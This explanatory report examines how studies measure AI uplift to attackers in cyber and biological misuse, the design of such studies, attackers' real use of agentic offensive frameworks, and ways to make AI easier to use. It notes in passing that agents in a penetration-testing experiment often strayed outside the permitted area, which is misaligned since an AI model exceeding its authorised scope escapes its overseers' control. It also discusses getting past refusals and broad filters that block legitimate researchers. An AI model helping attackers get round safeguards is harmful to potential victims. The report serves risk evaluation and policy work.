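Domain expertise may work differently, because experts are more likely to succeed without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. Half of the 157 participants had AI while they attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills.

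If those figures are right, a study with equal numbers of people with and without technical skills would find an average uplift of 11.5 points. If 80% of real attackers had technical skills, their average uplift would be only 7.6 points, so this time the study's estimate would be too high. The figures are uncertain, though, because the trial's estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant.

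The pattern could also reverse on harder tasks. Hardly anyone completed the two more difficult attacks, with or without AI. As models improve, the first people to complete these attacks with AI may be those who already know enough to direct the model and notice its mistakes. Uplift at one level of difficulty is a poor predictor of uplift at another, because experts have little room to improve on an easy task and novices may be unable to complete a very hard one even with help.

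### Who would attempt harm, and when

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they recruit students or professionals and have to guess which of an attacker's traits matter. They can calculate uplift for several plausible mixes of attacker skill levels and report the range. This requires separate results for each skill level, because an overall average can't be reweighted.

The mix also changes over time. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that people often confuse how well users can apply AI to a task now with how well they could a few years after a model's release, when they have had more practice. If the two columns of the invented example described the same people at two dates, uplift would rise from 5.25 to 16.5 points without any change in the model.

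Practice alone may not produce such a large shift. Longer-term Claude users succeeded only a few points more often than newer ones, and part of that lead may not come from learning. Ready-made tools could have a faster effect. Suppose a program lets low-skilled people get the same results as highly skilled ones, and half of the low-skilled people in the study's mix obtain it. The shares become 35%, 25% and 40%, and average uplift rises to 17.5 points without anyone learning anything.

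The later date matters especially for open-weight models, because if a later study finds that users have become more skilled, the developer can't tighten safeguards on copies people have already downloaded.

AI could also affect how many people try. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. They call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Outside a trial, people who would have given up at the start might go further.

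Suppose 100 people with the attackers' mix of skill attempt the task. On average, 4 succeed without AI and 20.5 succeed with it. If AI also leads 50 more people with the same mix to try, about 31 succeed. If those 50 instead have the study participants' mix, the total is only about 25. An uplift study can't detect either increase, because the researchers decide how many people attempt the task.

### Why a study can come out too low or too high

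Even with the right participants, the conditions of a study differ from those of a real attempt.

| Feature of the study | Likely error in estimated uplift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participants have no AI training | Too low | Attackers can practise or get help from someone skilled |
| The study lasts hours or days | Too low | Participants have little time to learn from failures |
| The comparison group secretly uses AI | Too low | Both groups get some of the benefit |
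| Participants receive AI training | Too high | Many attackers would have none |
| Participants receive pay, equipment and free time | Often too high | Many attackers would lack these or give up |
| Researchers select tasks that suit AI | Too high | A real attack includes steps where AI helps less |
| Researchers remove safeguards | Too high | Some attackers couldn't get past them |

Secret AI use is a particular problem when the comparison group is allowed to use the internet, since anyone can open a chatbot in another tab. Suppose AI access truly raises the success rate from 4% to 15%, an uplift of 11 points, but a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses AI and gets the full benefit. That group's success rate becomes 6.2%, and measured uplift falls to 8.8 points. Even participants who follow the rules may now get AI help from a search engine's summaries. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues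 (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, suggest that researchers may need to restrict which search engines and websites the comparison group can use.

The table lists pay as a source of overestimates, but it could also cause underestimates. A paid volunteer has less reason to persist than someone committed to an attack, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend performance bonuses to bring volunteers' motivation closer to an attacker's. But the bonuses could tempt people in the comparison group to cheat.

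Whether a study should remove a model's safeguards depends on the study's purpose. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-up messages. A trial without safeguards leaves out that delay, so it overstates what the same people could do with the public version of the model. However, it better shows what they could do if a working attack on the safeguards became widely available.

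Participants also know whether they have AI. Those who do may try harder because they expect to succeed, and those who don't may get discouraged. Researchers can't hide this with a placebo, as they could in a drug trial. They can keep graders from knowing who used AI, but participants' expectations can still affect their work.

The choice of task can lead a study to underestimate or overestimate misuse risk. A biological study may have to supply equipment for a single method, even if attackers could choose among several, so it could miss help that AI gives with the others. A study that finds large uplift on one step may overstate the uplift for the whole attack if people get stuck on other steps.

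Researchers rarely know the size of these errors, so they can't assume that errors in opposite directions cancel. They can sometimes measure one directly, for example by giving AI training to a random half of the participants in each group and comparing uplift with and without the training.

### Why a model's own score is not a bound

Users may get less out of a model than it can achieve alone, or they may add something of their own, so its standalone performance is not a safe upper or lower bound on what they could achieve with it.

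A model's performance on its own can overstate or understate what people achieve with it. Members of the public using AI models named a relevant medical condition about 60 percentage points less often than the same models did alone, but medical students using GPT-4o outscored the model alone on rheumatology cases.

A model's performance when tested without human users depends on how well the evaluators prompt it. Someone who plans an attack for months may try tools and methods that evaluators skipped in a week of testing. Evaluators can also get better results than any real user. If they generate 20 answers to each question and count it as solved when any answer is right, they are using an answer key that an attacker wouldn't have.

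A model's standalone performance doesn't measure uplift. A model that answers 90% of questions about a procedure adds little if people already get 88% right with a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that safety tests rarely measure how much models add to people's harmful capabilities beyond what conventional tools provide, and that fixed tests miss harms that develop over sustained use.

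A high score is still a good reason to strengthen safeguards without waiting for an uplift study. A low score is reassuring only if evaluators tried at least as hard to elicit the capability as a skilled attacker would.

### What methodologists recommend

STREAM, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, is meant to let outsiders judge whether evaluators tried hard enough to bring out what a model can do. It has 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the criteria on elicitation, a developer should state which versions of the model it tested, which safeguards were active and whether anyone tried to get past them. The developer should also describe the prompts and tools, and how many answers the model generated for each question. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak prompting or refusals.

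The 28 criteria cover only tests of models without human participants. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice based on interviews with people who had run them. Several interviewees said that results depend heavily on how proficient participants are with AI, and many had found that participants used it less than expected. Some participants, for instance, may not know that they can upload photographs of their laboratory work. A few interviewees, by contrast, had seen participants rely on the AI and forget that they could search the internet.

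Most of the interviewees thought that participants should have AI training or already know the tools when a study is meant to find the most a model could enable. McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both the AI group and the control group, because training only the AI group could also teach its members some biology. They recommend that developers publish participants' training and prior AI experience. If some details are too dangerous to publish, an independent body can inspect them and contribute a statement to the developer's report.

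The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed reported measuring participants' AI skill at recruitment, balancing it across groups and adjusting for it in the analysis. But if a study has only a handful of skilled users, balancing them across groups doesn't show how much they gain from AI.

A study could instead recruit equal numbers at each skill level. With 110 people and three levels, about 18 people at each level would have AI and 18 would not. The 36-point uplift of the highly skilled group in the example would have a margin of error of roughly 24 points, which is imprecise but would still show that these users gain substantially. Readers could combine the three results using their own assumptions about attackers' skill.

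Some researchers doubt that significance tests suit this field. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

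Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that people, motives and circumstances vary too much for formal tests to be useful. They recommend dividing a procedure into independent segments and recording the mistakes people make in each. In an early version of their study, ChatGPT often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would not have revealed this error. The error also suggests that, as a safeguard, models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

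In their pilot, experts helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by writing another prompt. This produced more observations of the later steps but made the success rates a poor guide to what people could do alone.

For sample size, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing 1 by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up each time, the AI group should have about 100 people. The reasoning is that persistent attackers can benefit from successes that are rare in any one attempt. Let p be the chance of success per attempt and q the chance of giving up after each failure. If attempts are independent, the chance of eventual success is:

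P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))

An attacker who has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt and a 1% chance of giving up after each failure eventually succeeds about 50% of the time. With a 50% chance of giving up after each failure, the attacker succeeds only about 2% of the time. If each person tested has a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 has a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and it takes about 300 people to raise that chance to 95%.

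*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines, including a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims that AI caused an effect, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. By the standard formula, a study needs about 70% more participants to meet the stricter threshold with the same chance of detecting a real effect.

A strict significance threshold makes sense for claims that AI improves productivity. It is riskier in safety testing if a developer treats a non-significant result as evidence that a model is harmless, because a stricter threshold makes such results more common. The guidelines also call for effect sizes with confidence intervals, which partly addresses this problem. For misuse decisions, the upper end of the interval is often the most useful number because it is the largest uplift the data can't rule out.

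A large trial could combine the two approaches by estimating uplift while observers record where people go wrong. These records would help predict whether a better model or a more skilled user would get past the same obstacles. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly propose running a few large studies and using the results to design cheaper tests for later models.

### What developers disclose

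Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, also called a model card, which is released with a new model. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that these cards often make it hard to know what an uplift study involved, including whether participants had a day or a week. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as an example of a report that omits key details for safety reasons. The interviews took place in mid-2025, so they don't cover newer cards.

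Anthropic measured 2.53-fold uplift for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4, according to Gupta and colleagues' review of earlier studies. In the invented example, AI raises the success rate from 4% to 9.25% for the study's participants (2.3-fold) and from 4% to 20.5% for the attackers (5.1-fold). A ratio like Anthropic's can therefore support a comparison between two models tested with similar people, but not an estimate of uplift for attackers whose skill differs from the participants'.

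Secrecy doesn't explain every omission. Amazon, for example, could have broken down its 2026 results by participants' AI experience without revealing anything about the attack plans.

Developers don't use the word "uplift" consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that OpenAI has used it to mean improvement from one model version to the next. That improvement can be large when the change in what people can do is small, or the reverse.

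### What real attackers do with AI

Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some evidence about real attackers. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that over the next two years, AI would help less-skilled criminals and activists more than state actors with reconnaissance and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). But it noted that the less-skilled groups would start from a low base in social engineering.

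A large increase in attacks took longer to appear. In late September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), so a risk estimate from the summer would have been out of date by winter.

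According to the NCSC, attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents through an attack. Developers originally designed these programs for authorised security testing, but attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illicit resellers. The leading framework was Artex, which the FBI said both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using.

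These frameworks are real examples of the ready-made tools described above. Their developers have already worked out how to prompt the models, connect them to tools and have them continue after a failure, so attackers don't need to. A trial in which novices type questions into a chat window could badly underestimate what the same people could do with one of these frameworks.

So far, though, the NCSC's evidence suggests faster and cheaper attacks more than new kinds of attack. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC wrote that the agents' tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The frameworks were quicker and searched more thoroughly than people working without them, and they cost little to run at scale. Their activity was also easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier. Ordinary security precautions would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had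 seen.

Most uplift studies measure whether a person completes one task, so they would miss an increase in how many attempts that person can make. Suppose an attacker breaks into 2% of the organisations they target. If AI leaves that rate unchanged but lets them target 500 organisations instead of 10, the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.2 to 10. A study that gave each participant one target would find no uplift.

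It is less clear whether unskilled people are now doing what once required expertise. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that AI is rapidly changing the gap between skill and ability, so people can do things they don't know how to do themselves. The frameworks make this plausible. In the NCSC's account, for example, an attacker can find in minutes a forgotten password key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, though that kind of search always took patience more than rare expertise.

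The NCSC's comparison with typical attackers doesn't settle the question, because typical attackers already know something about hacking. A complete beginner might gain a great deal from a tool that offers typical attackers nothing new. The rise in attacks could come from beginners, from experienced criminals who now attack more often, or from both. Victims usually can't tell which, since beginners' and experts' attacks using Artex may look much alike.

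AI companies are in a better position to judge how skilled an attacker is, because a person's requests can reveal whether they understand what they are doing. Companies have reported cases of misuse, and Aguirre and colleagues recommend that they work with security analysts on a shared database linking AI misuse to attacks. Such a database could show whether successful attackers are becoming less skilled. But it would miss many attackers who run open models on their own computers, and these may be the attackers who rely most on ready-made tools.

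Biological attacks are so rare that an absence of incidents is weak evidence of low risk, and a single successful attack could do enormous damage. Estimates of that risk will continue to rely on uplift studies, so it is important to know how skilled the participants in those studies were.

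## Making AI less dependent on the user's skill

If AI took less skill to use well, ordinary users would get more out of it, but so would unskilled people who want to cause harm. Developers can have the system do work that users now have to do themselves. Schools, employers and governments can instead try to make users more skilled.

### Rewriting the request

Jin and colleagues' automatic rewriter slightly narrowed an already small gap on medical questions that contained all the facts. Rewriting is riskier when the rewriter lacks information about what the user wants.

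Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested this with an image generator in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to reproduce a target image, such as a photograph of a building, by describing it to the generator. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the closest 20%.

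The researchers randomly gave each person one of three systems, without saying which:

- DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI image model
- DALL-E 3, its successor, with a hidden instruction that prevented most automatic rewriting
- DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without the user's knowledge

A program scored how similar each generated image was to the target. People using DALL-E 3 with little rewriting of their prompts came about 0.19 standard deviations closer than people using DALL-E 2. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the extra words seem to have been description rather than padding.

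Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for each model through the other model to find out how much of the gain came from the better model and how much from the better prompts.

| Prompts written by users of | Images made by | Similarity score compared with DALL-E 2 and its own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (not significant) |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
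| DALL-E 3 with rewriting | DALL-E 3 with rewriting | +0.0069 |

Prompts written for DALL-E 2 gained 0.0084 when run on DALL-E 3, which is 51% of the total gain of 0.0164. The other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to what DALL-E 3 could do. The adapted prompts hardly helped DALL-E 2, so detailed descriptions were useful only with a model that could follow them.

Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage (95% interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4, which rewrote the prompts, did not receive the target image, so it had no way to match details the prompt left out. If someone described a chair by a window, it might add curtains and evening light, making the picture richer but less like the target. Users compared each result with the target before changing their description, which the rewriter could not do. Because the rewriting was hidden, users also couldn't tell why a careful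 change to their prompt had not worked.

The published version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* adds a mid-2025 experiment in which another 1,857 people used the same three systems to design a logo from a short written brief. This time the better model accounted for 92.7% of the gain and better prompts for 7.2%, which was not distinguishable from zero. Prompt rewriting made no significant difference.

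Those percentages exaggerate the contrast between the two tasks. In standard deviations, better prompts added about 0.09 when people copied an image and 0.04 when they designed a logo. The contribution of the model itself changed more, rising from about 0.10 to 0.53. The logo briefs also listed required elements, such as a pine tree and hops for a brewery, so users had less to supply. A language model judged the logos, and the people who rated some of them often disagreed with one another.

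In both tasks, the better model improved the worst results most. When people copied an image, the estimated gain was about 0.022 for the worst results and 0.010 for the best. Upgrading the model therefore narrowed the differences in results, even though some of the gain depended on prompting.

DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 are now old, and in these experiments they processed each prompt separately. Many current tools use earlier messages in the conversation and accept a reference picture, so the 49% figure probably doesn't apply to them. The problem with rewriting is likely to last longer, because a rewriter can't supply facts that only the user has.

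### Asking the user

A system can get some of those facts by asking for them. Chatbots that did so were more accurate in the study of Fitbit users, but the study didn't test what people do with the answers.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, with a list of firm requirements. Half of the participants got an answer immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, then got an answer that followed those preferences.

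For every participant, two of the three answers broke one of the requirements. In one scenario, someone had to install the lock within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a lock they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
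| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Identified the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 30% (difference not significant) |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they checked less. They were especially likely to accept a faulty answer if the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% for other faults). Being asked about installation may have made people think the assistant had taken care of it.

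The questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Acceptance rates for correct and faulty answers differed by 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. People became more willing to accept both kinds, which was partly reasonable because the answers suited them better. Without questions, the software had picked the preferences at random.

Zheng and colleagues kept the number of faults the same in both groups, but good clarifying questions should reduce it. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are faulty without questions, and users accept 39% of those, or about eight. If users accept 52% of faulty answers when the AI asks questions first, the number of faulty answers would have to fall from 20 to 15 for users to accept no more of them than before. By this measure, clarifying questions are worthwhile if they prevent more than a quarter of the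 faults.

User ratings can't establish that. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared a health assistant that asks for context with the model it was built from, and found the assistant more helpful and efficient. That is good reason to expect people to tolerate the questions. But satisfaction also rose in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, even though people accepted more faulty answers.

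Clarifying questions also fail when the model doesn't ask about what matters, as happened with the vomiting patient in Hua and colleagues' test. And a user may not know the answer. Daniel could say when his profits began to fall, but he would have to check his accounts to find out which supplier had raised prices.

### Choosing settings and planning the work

Some systems can also estimate how difficult each request is and choose the model and the amount of reasoning to match, so people benefit from reasoning without having to know that the setting exists.

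Suppose 10 of a person's 100 requests need long reasoning, and a system that chooses the setting automatically detects eight of them. Someone who never changes the settings gets eight better answers. Someone who would have picked the slow setting for all ten gets two worse answers, unless they can override the system. Without an override, automatic choice narrows the gap partly by giving skilled users worse answers.

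The system can misjudge a request because it has little more than the text to go on. Daniel's one-line question about his café looks easy, and so might a casual message about a dangerous symptom. Companies also pay for the computing, so they have a reason to err on the side of too little reasoning, particularly for users who don't pay.

Reasoning added only a few points to GPT-5's score in Ku's law test, even though the questions were complete. It would help little with a question like Daniel's, because the model still wouldn't have the invoices.

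Given a goal and access to files and tools, an agent divides the work into steps, checks the results and tries again when something fails. If Daniel connected one to his accounts, it could open the dairy invoices that he never thought to mention. Agents are the most promising replacement for prompting skill because they can find facts that the user leaves out.

Agents still depend on the user in other ways. Novices in Anthropic's coding sessions succeeded less often than people who knew the subject. In the penetration-testing experiment, users sometimes had to tell an agent to keep going, and agents often strayed outside the permitted area.

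An agent corrects its own mistakes most easily when it can test the result, for example by running a program. No such test exists for an explanation of falling profits. An agent might mistakenly count the manager's whole salary as a cost of opening on Sundays, and Daniel would have to notice the error.

### Training and guidance

Employers and schools usually judge AI training by what trainees say about it or what they know at the end. Fewer studies measure whether trainees do better work.

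Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested how several kinds of support affect performance. They had 179 students, mostly in engineering, teach themselves about language models for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. The students then took an exam, with one page of notes allowed. Those who had used ChatGPT averaged 0.56 out of 1, compared with 0.48 for the others.

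The researchers also randomly gave different support to the ChatGPT users who had done poorly on a test at the start.

| Support for novices using ChatGPT | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| A list of topics to study, in a recommended order | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| An extra hour of study a day | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The guided novices scored higher on average and their scores varied less, while extra time made no difference. The evidence for the higher average is weak (p between 0.05 and 0.10). The groups must also have been small. If half of the students used ChatGPT, each of the four novice groups (the fourth could study together) had at most about 22 people.

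The list covered what students should learn, not how to prompt. It supplied some of the domain expertise that novices lack and that people need to ask good questions. But Anand and Idan didn't give the list to anyone studying without ChatGPT, so it may just be a good study guide that would have helped as much with a textbook. The exam also measured what students had learned rather than how well they could work with AI.

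The guidance seemed to help most among students who were less skilled with AI, which would explain the smaller spread. But it is unclear what the skill measure captured, because the paper describes it as a self-assessment in one place and as inferred from behaviour in another. Anand and Idan also recommend training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, but they didn't test any.

A trial in a real course points in a similar direction. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built an AI study assistant for an econometrics course at a Chilean university and ran two randomised interventions across seven sections. The first only encouraged students to use the assistant before their midterm exam, which made more of them aware of it and raised reported use. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* that guiding students'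 use improved learning, while access alone may not be enough.

Other studies observe how people behave after training. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a short workshop in a French middle school improved how students managed their use of a language model on science problems. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so differences between the classes could explain part of the result.

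In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 87 university educators who took an online course and then built chatbots. The educators used the parts of a prompt that the course gave as templates, but they rarely used strategies without a template and seldom revised their work after testing. Their tests missed 74% of the ways users later tried to misuse the chatbots. People seem to learn a formula from training more easily than a habit of checking and revising, although following up is a large part of skill in conversation.

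Tests of AI knowledge can also miss what people learn. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), two groups of trainees in a robotics programme improved on quizzes about the course material, but their scores on a general AI literacy test didn't rise significantly. The groups were so small (the first had 13 trainees) that a real improvement could easily have gone undetected. The result is still a reason to measure training by the work people do afterwards.

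None of this shows that a general prompting course produces lasting gains in performance. The evidence is better for task-specific guidance, such as the ready-made prompt and complete cases that Roemer and colleagues gave medical students, though even that trial had no group that used AI without guidance.

### Literacy laws and national programmes

The EU has recently relaxed its main rule on AI training. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them to ensure their staff were AI literate. In 2025, the European Commission advised that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

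The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, replaced that article. Organisations now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to the regulation, strict duties didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. The regulation also requires the Commission and member states to help, partly by publishing practical examples of how to comply.

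The old duty was worded more strongly, but it isn't clear that it made people better at using AI. An organisation could have met either version with a course that improved nobody's work. The duty also covers only staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, so it does little for someone at home who asks a chatbot about a headache. Governments could use some of the promised support to compare how well different kinds of training help people with real tasks.

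OpenAI works with governments on programmes that combine access to its models with training. Education for Countries, which it announced in January 2026, offers AI tools, certificates for students and teachers, and research on how AI affects learning. The first partners include Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

OpenAI's announcement says that differences in how countries use AI already translate into productivity gains, but it gives no results from the programmes. Its usage data suggest that national wealth isn't the main obstacle, since Vietnam and Pakistan are among the leading users of its agentic tools. But these data measure use, which a programme could raise by handing out subscriptions without making anyone more skilled. A partner country could measure the training's effect on students' work by introducing it in randomly chosen schools a year before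 the others.

### When unskilled users mean harm

Each of these remedies can also help someone with bad intentions. Clarifying questions show a novice which details matter, and knowing that is a form of expertise. An agent keeps trying after a failure that would have made its user give up. The attack frameworks the NCSC described already do the prompting and planning for their users.

How much this adds to misuse depends on how skilled would-be attackers already are. In the invented example used earlier to compare study participants with attackers, people with low, middle and high skill succeeded 5%, 15% and 40% of the time with AI. Suppose a better design brings everyone with low skill up to the middle level. Average success would rise from 9.25% to 16.25% among the study's participants, 70% of whom had low skill, but only from 20.5% to 22.5% among the attackers, 20% of whom had low skill.

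If ordinary users resemble the participants and the numbers are similar for legitimate tasks, making AI easier to use would help ordinary users far more than attackers. But if most would-be attackers are unskilled too, they would gain the same 7 points. Easier tools could also lead more people to attempt attacks.

One response is to give everyone the same help but restrict particular subjects, as the law sometimes does. The European Union's July regulation bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It bans supplying a system not designed for that purpose if the system lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly create such images "without requiring significant technical modification". This makes developers responsible for what users can obtain without much technical skill.

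Restrictions by subject work well there because such images have hardly any legitimate use without consent. But much of biology and computer security is dual-use. A filter strict enough to stop attackers will often block researchers too, and users who don't know how to rephrase a request may find it hardest to get help after a refusal. Prompting skill would then matter again in the subjects where the developer tried to make it irrelevant. A model could ask about the user's purpose instead of refusing, but that would also encourage malicious users to make up a more convincing one.

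Developers could instead vary how much an AI helps according to who the user is. Anyone could use an agent to do accounts or book travel, for example, but only verified professionals could use one to look for weaknesses in software. This allows more help with dual-use work than a uniform rule. Its main drawback is that it excludes many of the people easier AI is supposed to serve, so credentials would replace prompting skill as the source of unequal access.

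A narrower approach would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with producing a virus that could cause a pandemic, and make everything else as easy to use as possible. Few ordinary users would notice the restrictions. However, this approach would not address harms that are individually smaller but much more common. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described were mostly familiar ones, so restricting exceptional capabilities would have done little to stop them. Developers would also have to know which capabilities are the most dangerous, and the uplift studies they could use to find out include few skilled users and often become outdated quickly.

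These approaches suit different subjects, so a company doesn't have to choose one for its whole product. Questions like Daniel's carry almost no risk of misuse, so there is no good reason to keep good answers to them hard to get. Narrow limits seem right for help with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, because a mistake could be irreversible and few people have a legitimate need for that help. Verification fits computer security better, since many defenders can show which systems they protect, but people without an employer need a way to get verified too.

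Any restriction is weaker where a capable open-weight model is available. A company that runs its models itself can test each new aid before release. It could repeat its uplift study with novices, switching on the clarifying questions or the agent for half of those who have AI. If the aid raised success on dangerous tasks, the company could switch it off for those tasks only.
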